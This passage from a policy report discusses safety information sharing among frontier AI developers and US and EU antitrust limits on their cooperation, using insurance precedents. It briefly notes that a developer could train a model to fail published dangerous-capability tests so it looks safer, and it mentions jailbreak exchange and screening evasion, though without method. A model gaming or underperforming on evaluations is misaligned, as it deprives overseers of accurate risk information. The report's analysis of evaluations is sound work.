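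A third document, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), explains why the agreement is so narrow. Companies stop sharing if they fear that it will lead to regulatory penalties, help competitors or expose them to legal liability. Recipients are therefore allowed to use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving tests, safeguards or incident plans. The Forum also thinks a narrow scope brings the right technical teams together and spares them many irrelevant reports.

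The May brief also warns governments not to let voluntary sharing trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. That effect is plausible, though the Forum's members would also benefit from lighter reporting duties. A government could avoid the problem by requiring companies to report serious incidents whether or not they had told their rivals.

The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies. It has not published how many items they shared, who contributed most or which safeguards changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether a member is free-riding, though other members may know.

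### Which subjects came first

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also begun to exchange commercially valuable information through the Forum about Chinese companies that copy their models, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The copying is done by distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one, often at a much lower cost than building it from scratch. Developers legitimately distill their own models, but their terms of service forbid competitors to do so.

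US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year, according to a person familiar with their findings. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, and the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment.

Copying is also a safety problem. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told a US House subcommittee that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the new model openly, anyone can misuse it. The companies would still have had a good reason to cooperate even if the copies had been safe.

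| Subject | What the discloser gains when rivals know | What it gives up | Sharing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and security flaws | Fewer accidents that damage the whole industry | Little, once it has fixed the flaw | Yes |
| Signs of copying | A better chance of catching a common competitor | Some detail about its users and defences | Yes, but limited |
| Prompts for testing safeguards | Less duplicated work | Little | Yes |
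| Dangerous capabilities | Earlier warning for everyone | Hints about coming products | Covered by the agreement, but the Forum has published no example |
| How much risk to accept | Pressure on careless rivals | Freedom to decide for itself | Not covered |

Companies began by sharing information about threats from outsiders, which revealed little about how good their next product would be. This fits Gal-Or and Ghose's model. The Forum's success with jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that members would share capability results for unreleased models, and a common assessment of catastrophic risk would need those results.

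Members shared jailbreaks before the reports about copying appeared, so profit does not fully explain why they share. Legal doubt slows this sharing. The companies were unsure how much existing antitrust guidance let them tell each other about copying, and Meserole asked for clearer rules on antitrust and export controls. He also wanted the government to explain when it might have to publish sensitive information that a company had given it voluntarily.

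### What openness costs

Even a developer that wants to disclose everything should keep its test questions private, because published questions can end up in the text that developers use to train later models. Suppose a model would score 40% on a 100-question test it had never seen, but it saw the answers to 30 of the questions during training. It gets those 30 right and 40% of the other 70, so it scores 58%.

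A model that has seen the answers to a published test of dangerous abilities can look more dangerous than it is, and its developer can then dismiss a real warning as memorisation. The developer could also train the model to refuse or fail the published questions, which would make it look safer than it is. Test designers can look for leaks by publishing half of the questions and hiding the other half, as MLCommons does with AILuminate. A model that scored 58% on the public half and 40% on the hidden half would probably have seen some of the answers.

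Tests can also stop being useful because models get better, even if the questions stay secret. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology.

Biology questions are also dangerous because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon may itself contain useful advice. The Forum's members and their partners dealt with this problem when they funded the Virology Capabilities Test through the AI Safety Fund. According to SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed it, the test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, such as growing viruses and working out why an experiment has failed. Many of the answers depend on practical knowledge that textbooks rarely teach. The test includes methods that could be used for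 good or harm, but leaves out overtly hazardous material.

Even so, SecureBio restricts who can see it. The Frontier Model Forum says that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the questions. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, which tracks scores on the test, quotes Anthropic as saying that the major developers share it through the Forum. This is probably the closest thing they have to a common test for catastrophic risk.

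The scores themselves are public. The 2025 results below come from TakeOverBench. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release and GPT-5.6 Sol for the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The figures for human experts and Claude Mythos Preview come from *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests.

| Who took the test | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 22.1% |
| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
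| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% |

All five models scored at least about twice as high as the experts, and SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat every expert who took the test. The small differences between the leading models are harder to interpret because Anthropic and SecureBio may have used different settings.

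A high score rules out the comforting argument that models lack the practical knowledge to help a novice make a virus. It does not show that a model could give that help successfully, since answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying it out.

### Releasing information in tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) suggests dividing information by how widely it should be shared. Testers would share something more widely only when they are confident that doing so will not help an attacker or draw attention to a dangerous idea.

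| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, the general method, harmless sample tasks, the main findings and the study's limits |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Complete accounts of how an attack might happen, detailed methods and detailed analysis |
| Private | The developer, the tester and sometimes the government | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test data |

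Information can move between tiers. A developer might reveal a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as twelve months.

One of SecureBio's published reports quotes GPT-5.5 declining to recommend a tool for designing a protein and then naming several suitable tools anyway, with the purpose and the names blanked out. Readers learn that a refusal can still contain useful help, without getting the help themselves. In a later report, SecureBio disclosed that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards could usually get a genetic sequence past a commercial screening system. It called the method known but inconvenient, and did not describe it. The disclosure warns companies that rely on such screening, but it also lets attackers know that a way exists.

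The experts whom the Forum consulted disagreed about whether to publish the techniques that testers use to draw out a model's full abilities. Many were in favor, but there was no consensus, so the Forum put the techniques in the middle tier. This is unfortunate, because outsiders can't compare results without knowing how hard the testers tried. As a partial solution, the Forum suggests publishing the amount of effort, such as the number of hours, without the details.

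A shared framework could use the same approach. Anyone could read and criticise the definitions, scoring rules and software. Only approved testers would get the questions and the detailed risk models for biological attacks. Results for an unreleased model would go only to its developer, the assessor and, where necessary, a government. When the developer released the model, it would publish the overall result but keep the detailed results confidential.

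Companies can also use confidentiality as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. The Forum's brief allows developers to publish less when a test goes badly. For instance, if a model has crossed a capability threshold, they may publish only the overall level of risk. There are good safety reasons for this, but a reader who knows the rule can infer bad news from a report with little detail. A developer that wants to avoid that inference might then describe a bad result as harmless. Some experts told the Forum that a company should disclose more when it says its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim.

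Developers could reduce the problem by deciding what to publish before they run the test. They could also let an outside assessor see everything and say publicly whether each omission was justified. SB 53 already lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or security, but the company must describe and justify the redactions, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

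Restricting the questions also gives power to whoever approves the testers. If the Forum approved them, xAI and the Chinese developers would depend on competitors for access. An independent organisation can avoid this by running the test itself. SecureBio publishes scores for models from nine companies, so a developer can be compared with its rivals without having the questions. But when SecureBio tests a model on the developer's own servers, it has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them or train on them.

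## When has competition law stopped insurers from working together on risk?

Developers can judge from insurers' experience how much of their worry about competition law is justified. Insurers have pooled loss records since the nineteenth century, mostly without legal trouble. They have run into it over recommended prices, standard policy wording and shared climate targets.

### Two tests for agreements between rivals

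The main US law on agreements between competitors is the Sherman Act of 1890. Its text bans every agreement "in restraint of trade", but courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, according to *Legal Principles Defining the Scope of the Federal Antitrust Exemption for Insurance* (2005), a legal opinion from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Courts have two ways to decide what is unreasonable.

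Some agreements are illegal per se, which means a court does not ask whether they did harm or had a good purpose. These include agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, and some boycotts, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone.

Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs harm against benefit. The challenger must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. The challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

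If ten insurers paid for a joint study of flood risk, a court would apply the rule of reason and probably allow it. But they would break the law if they agreed to charge at least $500 for flood cover, even if $500 were a fair price.

### How US insurers came to pool their losses

Fire insurers in the nineteenth century cut their prices in years with few fires, and many could not pay their customers after a large fire. They began to pool their loss records to set more accurate prices. Small insurers gained most because they had few records of their own. Many states also encouraged insurers to set prices together, because the states feared bankruptcies more than high prices. Federal law did not prevent this, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1868 that an insurance policy was not interstate commerce.

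In 1942 the Justice Department charged the South-Eastern Underwriters Association, its nearly 200 member companies and 27 individuals with fixing prices and monopolising the market. The Supreme Court decided two years later that the Sherman Act did apply to insurers, which put their joint work in doubt. Congress responded with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. As GAO explains, the act exempts an activity from federal antitrust law if it meets three conditions:

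- it is part of the "business of insurance", such as estimating losses or setting rates
- state law regulates it
- it involves no boycott, coercion or intimidation

By 1951 every state had a law regulating the price of property and casualty insurance. Courts have since narrowed the antitrust exemption. It covers particular activities rather than insurance companies as a whole, so it does not protect insurers that divide up territory or agree with garages on repair prices.

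Congress narrowed the exemption again in January 2021, when it added a subsection on health insurance to the United States Code's *Suspension until June 30, 1948, of application of certain Federal laws* (2021). Health insurers lost most of the exemption, but Congress still let them compile past losses together, even though it wanted more competition.

### Why ISO stopped recommending prices

Several rating bureaus merged in 1971 to form the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which collected insurers' loss data and estimated future claims. Some earlier bureaus had been cartels with compulsory membership and "stamping offices" that enforced their prices, as an ISO executive told the US Senate (Thompson (2006), in *Testimony of Mr. Kevin Thompson*). ISO never required insurers to use its figures, but it published advisory rates, which were complete recommended prices, including expenses and a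 5% profit margin.

A recommended price can bring rivals' prices together even if nobody has to charge it. California's insurance commissioner, Roxani Gillespie, told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that insurers charge less than ISO's rate when competition is strong and "revert to the full advisory rate" when cover is scarce. She blamed this for "horrendous price increases". California barred ISO from recommending rates from January 1988 but let it keep publishing loss costs, which are estimates of the claims insurers will have to pay (Los Angeles Times' *State Limits Use of ISO Advisory Rate by Insurers*). In 1989 ISO began making the same change in every state, according to Verisk's *ISO Celebrates Its Silver Anniversary*.

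An invented example shows the difference. Suppose ISO expects claims to average $600 per policy.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $600 | $600 | $540, as its customers have fewer accidents |
| Share of the price for expenses and profit | 30% | 24% | 30% |
| Price | $857 | $789 | $771 |

If ISO recommended a price of $857, insurers B and C could charge it too and keep the difference. If ISO publishes only the $600, each insurer has to work out its own price, and B and C have a reason to undercut A.

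Insurers still share the largest part of the calculation, a forecast. ISO adjusts past losses for trends such as inflation and people's readiness to sue. Thompson acknowledged that critics thought insurers could do this themselves, but argued that the expense would keep many out of the market. In 2005, ISO spent more than $11 million on its general liability products, which cover over 1,100 kinds of business. An insurer with $50 million of premiums in that line paid about $75,000 for them. ISO was defending its own product, but the figures suggest that a shared estimate can increase competition by letting small companies take part.

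In 1994 insurers also gave up control of ISO and their say over its loss costs, rules and forms. ISO became a for-profit company in 1997 and is now part of Verisk, which also owns one of the two dominant catastrophe modellers. Its independence made collusion harder, but insurers now had to buy essential data from a company they did not control. The members of Oasis have tried to avoid this by keeping ownership of their platform.

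### Hartford Fire v. California

ISO also writes standard policy wording, which lets customers compare prices for the same cover. In 1988 a group of states began a lawsuit over how insurers had used that process. According to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the states alleged that 32 insurers, reinsurers, brokers and trade bodies, including ISO, had conspired to remove cover for "long-tail" risks from standard liability policies. Claims for these risks, such as slow pollution, may arrive many years later. The defendants had allegedly manipulated ISO's drafting process and boycotted insurers that wanted to keep offering the wider cover.

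In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. et al. v. California et al.* (1993), the US Supreme Court allowed most of the disputed claims to continue. The defendants argued that the McCarran-Ferguson Act protected them, but the court held that the states had described a boycott, which the act does not protect. The court did not decide whether the alleged boycott had happened.

The justices defined a boycott narrowly. If several reinsurers refuse to cover an insurer's pollution policies until it changes the wording of those policies, that is only a joint agreement on terms. If they also refuse to cover its unrelated fire policies until it gives in, it is a boycott, because they are using one transaction to force a change in another. The distinction matters mainly to insurers, whose joint agreements on terms may be exempt from competition law. Companies in other industries have no such exemption, so they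 can break the law without a boycott.

The Court also let the claims against reinsurers in London go ahead. The reinsurers had argued that an American court should leave them to British law, but British law did not require the conduct the states alleged. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2023), the Sherman Act reaches conduct abroad that has substantial, intended effects in the United States. A consortium therefore cannot avoid the act by meeting in another country.

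The defendants settled in 1995 for $36 million and accepted a five-year injunction. The states had objected to how rivals used a common text against each other, but they spent much of the money on more shared knowledge about risk. They put $21 million into an institute to help public bodies and small businesses manage risk, and $5.2 million into a database of public bodies' risks.

### Europe's safe harbour for shared statistics

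The European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, but allows those whose benefits outweigh the restriction. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefits, the restriction must be no greater than necessary, and enough competition must remain. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. A block exemption instead gives them a safe harbour by declaring a whole category of agreements lawful in advance.

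Insurers had one from 1992, and the last version was the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 267/2010* (2010). It covered joint compilations of what risks had cost in the past, tables of death, illness and accident rates, and studies of how outside events might affect future claims. To qualify, the results had to:

- identify no individual insurer or customer
- state that they were non-binding
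- give no indication of what insurers should charge
- be available on reasonable and equal terms to any insurer that asked, including one not yet in the market
- be available to consumer and customer groups with a good reason to see them

Insurers lost the protection if they promised each other not to use any other compilation. Statistics on past costs also had to be as detailed as was statistically sensible, because finer categories give insurers more room to set different prices.

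The regulation allowed insurers to withhold results from consumer and customer groups when publication would endanger public security. Its examples were the security systems of nuclear plants and weaknesses in flood defences. AI developers have the same problem with tests for biological weapons. The regulation shows that competition law can allow some secrecy within an open framework.

The European Commission let the exemption lapse on 31 March 2017. Its *On the functioning of Commission Regulation (EU) No 267/2010* (2016) makes clear that it still thought pooling statistics was useful, but its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors now covered the same issues. Insurers warned that large companies might stop sharing data with small ones if the law became less certain, but most respondents did not quantify the harm. The law firm William Fry's *European Commission Confirms Insurance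 Block Exemption Regulation to Lapse* (2017) points out that joint work did not become illegal, but insurers now had to assess its legality themselves.

### The collapse of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance was a United Nations-backed group whose members promised to bring the greenhouse gas emissions associated with their insurance policies to net zero by 2050. At its height it had 30 members, accounting for about 15% of the world's insurance premiums (Sheehan, 2023, *Munich Re quits Net-Zero Insurance Alliance*). In January 2023 the alliance gave members six months to set their first targets. Each member could choose which of several types of target to set and how to meet it.

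Munich Re (2023) left on 31 March, saying that insurers could do little together without "material antitrust risks". Zurich and Hannover Re followed. On 15 May, 23 state attorneys general wrote to the remaining members, demanding documents and warning that the alliance appeared to break antitrust law. The Kentucky Attorney General (2023) published the letter, which makes three main points:

- The alliance called its rules non-binding, but members had to comply or explain why they had not. The attorneys general called such disclaimers "meaningless".
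- Targets for cutting clients' emissions could amount to a boycott of oil, gas and transport companies, and raise prices.
- Some states forbid insurers to vary their terms for reasons unrelated to risk or expense.

Wilkes (2023), in *Breakup of Insurers’ Climate Coalition Driven by U.S. Regulation Fears*, reported that another 12 members had left by 2 June. They included AXA, which had chaired the alliance. Only 11 of the 30 members remained at the last count, according to Insurance Insider's *FIT for purpose*.

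No court had ruled against the alliance, and its members might have won in court. They chose their own targets, and lawyers had assured insurers that they were not breaking US antitrust law. California's former insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, saw no merit in the accusation. But the attorneys general had a stronger case than they would have had against a table of loss costs, because the alliance asked competitors to treat certain customers differently for reasons other than the risk of insuring them.

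Antitrust law was probably not the only reason members left. Two industry sources and a former regulator told Wilkes that insurers were especially exposed because US states regulate them. Alliances of banks and asset managers, which answer mainly to federal regulators, had received similar threats but had lost few members by then. Only Munich Re had explained its departure publicly, so any account of the others' reasons is partly guesswork.

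The UN closed the alliance on 25 April 2024 and replaced it with the Forum for Insurance Transition to Net Zero, which has weaker membership requirements (Jessop (2024), *Global Insurers’ Climate Alliance Relaunches After Member Exodus*). UNEP FI's *New UN multistakeholder forum to drive progress on the insurance transition* (2024) describes the differences: a UN agency chairs the forum, targets are voluntary, 16 insurance regulators advise it, three of them from US states, and it has antitrust lawyers from three firms. The forum started with 19 insurers, but Allianz, AXA, Munich Re, Swiss Re and Zurich were not among them. It is still active and published a guide to planning in June 2026 (UNEP FI, *Forum for Insurance Transition to Net Zero*).

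### Rules for designing a shared framework

The clearest lesson is that companies should share estimates of risk but decide separately how to act on them. ISO could keep publishing expected losses after it stopped recommending prices. The attorneys general focused on the climate alliance's targets, while the new forum still works on how to measure emissions. An AI framework would be in a similar legal position if it set out how to test a model and let each developer decide when to release it and what to charge. This is a real drawback for safety, because it leaves out the common threshold for action at the top of the ladder of sharing.

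Members also have to be free in practice to depart from the framework. Under ISO's by-laws, no insurer has to use its figures, and ISO gives insurers the underlying statistics so that they can work out their own. A rule that developers must follow a method or explain to each other why they haven't would look more like the climate alliance's rule. It would be safer for a government to require the explanation, because the duty would then not come from an agreement between rivals.

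Competitors should not control the text or see each other's data. When Thompson testified in 2006, insurers elected only three of ISO's eleven directors. They could attend its panels but could not discuss any insurer's prices or intentions there, and an ISO lawyer attended every meeting. ISO did not publish any single insurer's data. Combining data hides each company's results less well when there are few companies. If three developers report a total of 12 serious incidents and one of them had two, that developer knows the other two had ten between them. The Commission's guidelines treat sharing combined data as mostly harmless "unless it takes place in a tight oligopoly", a market with very few sellers, which fairly describes frontier AI.

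Anyone affected, including newcomers and critics, should be able to get the framework on equal terms, except for dangerous details. Equal access is fairer and also makes it harder for the founders to use a common standard against a rival, as the states alleged insurers did in *Hartford Fire*.

Finally, a consortium should ask the authorities before it starts. ISO's *Request for Business Review* (1992) asked the Justice Department to examine a planned tool for comparing insurance prices before the bureau put it on sale. A favourable answer from the department would reassure members more than advice from their own lawyers, but it would not stop a state from suing. Having a neutral body write the standard also doesn't help much if companies then appear to act on it together. ESG Today's *23 State Coalition Warns SBTi, Financial Firms Over Antitrust Risk* describes a later letter in which 23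 states suggested that a climate standard for financial firms amounted to an agreement to cut off funding and insurance for oil and gas. The states sent that warning to SBTi, which wrote the standard, as well as to the firms.

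## What may competing AI developers agree on under competition law?

US antitrust law probably lets competing AI developers agree on how to test their models for dangerous abilities, but not on how fast to build the models. Several kinds of agreement fall between these two, and it is unclear whether they are legal. Since September 2026, developers, federal officials and a group of paying subscribers have been arguing over how far AI companies may cooperate on safety and whether they need special permission.

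### Six agreements in order of legal risk

AI developers face the same two legal tests as other companies. Courts automatically condemn agreements to limit output and apply the rule of reason to most other agreements. The table lists six agreements that AI developers might make, in order of increasing legal risk.

| Agreement | What a company reveals or gives up | Likely treatment in the US |
|---|---|---|
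| Common vocabulary | Almost nothing | Lawful |
| Published test method | Little, if it can still use other methods | Rule of reason; probably lawful if open to all |
| Exchange of threats and flaws | Technical details of attacks and defences | Rule of reason; probably lawful |
| Joint testing of unreleased models | Hints about what it will sell and when | Rule of reason; depends on who sees the results |
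| Common thresholds for release | Freedom to sell a model that crosses the threshold | Serious risk that a court sees a limit on output |
| Joint slowdown | Freedom to develop at its own pace | Probably condemned outright |

The risk rises at first because the information reveals more about a company's commercial plans. If developer A tells developer B about a trick that gets past models' safety training, B can protect its own model and learns little about A's business. But if A lets B test an unreleased model that is hardly better than A's last one, B knows it can keep its prices up for a few more months.

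Nicholas Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks most joint testing and incident sharing would survive a legal challenge (*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). Felstead is more worried about companies that also exchange release dates or pricing plans, or can infer them from a rival's model. An outside assessor could avoid much of this problem by testing both companies' models and giving each company only its own results.

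In the last two rows, the agreement itself limits what companies may sell. The law firm Holland & Knight gives the example of a shared checkpoint. If a model can break into software at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain agreed safety certifications before developing it further or releasing it. Every company that signs would hold back products under the same conditions.

A good motive may not make such an agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic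 and would fall mostly on people who are not parties to any sale. The second reason is weak because bad engineering also harms people who did not hire the engineer, such as those who cross a badly built bridge. The scale of the harm is a better argument, but no court has yet accepted it for AI.

### Voluntary or binding

A shared framework could be nearly as safe as a common vocabulary or nearly as risky as a joint slowdown, depending on what its users promise each other. Felstead shows how much this matters with a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes after meeting certain safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions:

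- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. There is no agreement, so there is little legal risk.
- Developers sign a contract to pause together. A court could well condemn this as a limit on output.
- Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, which tells all of them when one model fails. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
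- A law requires the pause. Companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

Felstead suggests comparing the version with an auditor to a sports league. The Supreme Court has accepted that teams in a league must agree on some rules, because without them there would be no contest to sell. The comparison does not fit AI very well, since developers already sell models without agreeing to pause. They would have to argue that nobody could safely sell the next generation without common limits.

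A company's safety staff would want a pause agreement to include firm commitments, notice of failed tests, checks on whether rivals have stopped, and penalties for those that have not. Its lawyers would want to leave these out because, as Felstead points out, they all help to prove that the companies made an agreement.

A shared framework is a published test method if developers use it voluntarily to measure a dangerous ability in the same way and each decides for itself what to do about the result. It becomes a common threshold for release if they promise each other to withhold any model that scores above a given level.

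Conditional promises are harder to classify. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is one company's statement of its own intentions, but if its rivals publicly accept, a plaintiff can argue that the statements together form an agreement.

Even a voluntary method can harm competition by shutting out smaller companies. If the method required an expensive laboratory trial, and large customers bought only models that had passed it, a start-up might be unable to afford the trial. The companies that wrote the method would then have raised their rivals' costs, whether or not they meant to.

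### What US law already protects

Three existing instruments could cover parts of a shared framework.

| Instrument | What it covers | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing under a contract, and the work of standards bodies | Outright condemnation and, after notice to the government, triple damages | Anyone can still sue under the rule of reason; limits on sales get no protection |
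| 2014 statement on cybersecurity information | Exchange of technical details about cyber threats | In practice, a federal case | States and private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Business review letter | One proposed project | Uncertainty about what the Justice Department intends | The department can change its mind, and states and private plaintiffs can still sue |

Congress passed the first version of the research act in 1984, after its supporters argued that fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology. Congress extended the act to standards bodies in 2004. The act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects, even when a state or a private plaintiff brings the case.

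The limit on damages could greatly reduce what companies owe. Suppose a court found that a joint project had cost 10 million subscribers $20 each, or $200 million in total. The companies would normally owe three times that, or $600 million. If they had notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of the project under the act, they would owe only $200 million. A company that wins such a case may also recover its legal fees.

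Developers who design a test together, or compare measures of how well models resist attack, would probably qualify under the act. A joint pause would not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide a product. It also excludes exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales unless the project reasonably requires them. The protection for standards bodies does not extend to the companies that take part in them, so developers writing a framework through such a body might also want their own research contract.

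The Justice Department and the FTC issued the 2014 statement. According to an October 2026 legal analysis on Mondaq, the statement covers technical information such as the signatures of known attacks, but is less helpful for sharing information about model capabilities, release timing or the pace of development. A list of jailbreaks closely resembles a list of computer viruses, but a warning that a rival's next model can design a pathogen does not, even though it may be more urgent. The statement describes how the agencies expect to act. Courts may find it persuasive in a private or state case but do not have to follow it.

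Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which created an antitrust exemption for companies that share signs of cyber threats or ways to defend against them. Felstead wants a similar exemption for information about the risks of frontier models. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one that would protect companies from damages for honest cooperation. Its draft would also let the federal agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct, so the government could still end a project that turned into a cartel.

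Companies can request a business review letter by describing a plan to the Justice Department before they carry it out. The department can answer that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead found no legal obstacle to AI developers making such a request. He suspects that they fear the third answer, because they would draw the department's attention without learning whether it intends to sue.

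A favourable letter can still be useful. In 2020 the department reviewed Avanci's 5G platform, which licenses many companies' mobile-phone patents together. According to ICLE, a law and economics research centre, the department concluded that the platform was unlikely to harm competition, partly because patent owners could still license their patents separately. AI developers could make a similar case if each kept the right to use other tests and to decide alone when to release a model.

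### The withdrawn guidelines

Companies also used to have general guidance in the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies would assess joint projects and set out two "safety zones" in which the agencies presumed a project lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. The other covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Neither zone protected agreements that courts condemn outright.

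Felstead doubts that these zones would have helped frontier developers. The market-share limit would have ruled them out, since three developers dominate the market. The research zone might have covered a project between two companies. For example, if OpenAI and Anthropic had designed tests together, they could have pointed to Google, Meta and SpaceXAI as three independent efforts. A framework written by the whole industry would have left too few companies outside it for the zone to apply.

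The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. They said the safety zones might have no basis in the antitrust statutes and that parts of the guidelines were outdated. Two FTC commissioners dissented. One, Melissa Holyoak, warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark". The other, Andrew Ferguson, now chairs the FTC.

In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines. Several submissions asked them to protect joint safety work by AI developers. ICLE asked them to restore the 20% zone, add a 25% zone for joint research, and state clearly that courts should apply the rule of reason to open safety standards. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division said the department was considering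 guidance specifically on AI safety. As of early December, the agencies do not appear to have published either the new guidelines or the AI safety guidance.

### The dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: developers would give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global arrangement. Amodei acknowledged that the agreement between companies was legally difficult. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), he asked the US government to mediate or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

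OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting to work with competitors on safety. Its top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk about it, The Indian Express reported.

Amodei and Lehane were partly talking about different agreements. Existing law allows developers to discuss how to test a model. Amodei also wanted limits on progress, which according to Holland & Knight could include limits on the computing power used in training and on the use of AI to improve AI. The phrase "safety conversations" hid this difference, because a conversation that ends in a common limit has produced an agreement. The request also seems to have grown. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption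 Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

Current and former officials were mostly unsympathetic:

| Who | Position | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ferguson | FTC chairman, giving a personal opinion | "Everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption |
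| Stanley Woodward | Head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division | Existing law can accommodate safety work, and any frontier developer with a concern can have a meeting |
| Jonathan Kanter | Woodward's predecessor in the Biden administration | Antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety, and companies can make safe products without coordinating |
| Lina Khan | Former FTC chair | Existing laws already deal with dangerous products, and AI is not exempt from them |
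| Aidan Gomez | Co-founder of Cohere, a smaller developer | A few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules behind a waiver |

Ferguson worried that large developers would benefit from both the regulation, which would make it expensive for new companies to enter the market, and the exemption, which would let existing companies compete less hard with each other. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* made much the same argument. It also quoted Amodei's view that regulating all US frontier companies would be the most effective way to slow down. A legal requirement would remove most of the antitrust problem, but these critics object to regulation as well as to the exemption.

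The suspicion is reasonable when the exemption covers a slowdown, because the leading companies could profit from one. It is much weaker when the exemption covers only test methods and reports of flaws, especially if newcomers can use them too. But the officials' reassurance was narrower than it sounded. Woodward pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a model, and neither he nor Kanter said that rivals may agree to slow down.

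Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought that guidance or prompt business review letters would help. One pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all.

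### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying US subscribers to these products. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make their subscriptions worth less.

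Most of the plaintiffs' evidence is public. Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded in agreement on the day the essay appeared. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) adds that the complaint traces the coordination to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The statement mentioned the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

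The subscribers object to rivals deciding together to slow down. They accept that each company may choose to slow down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

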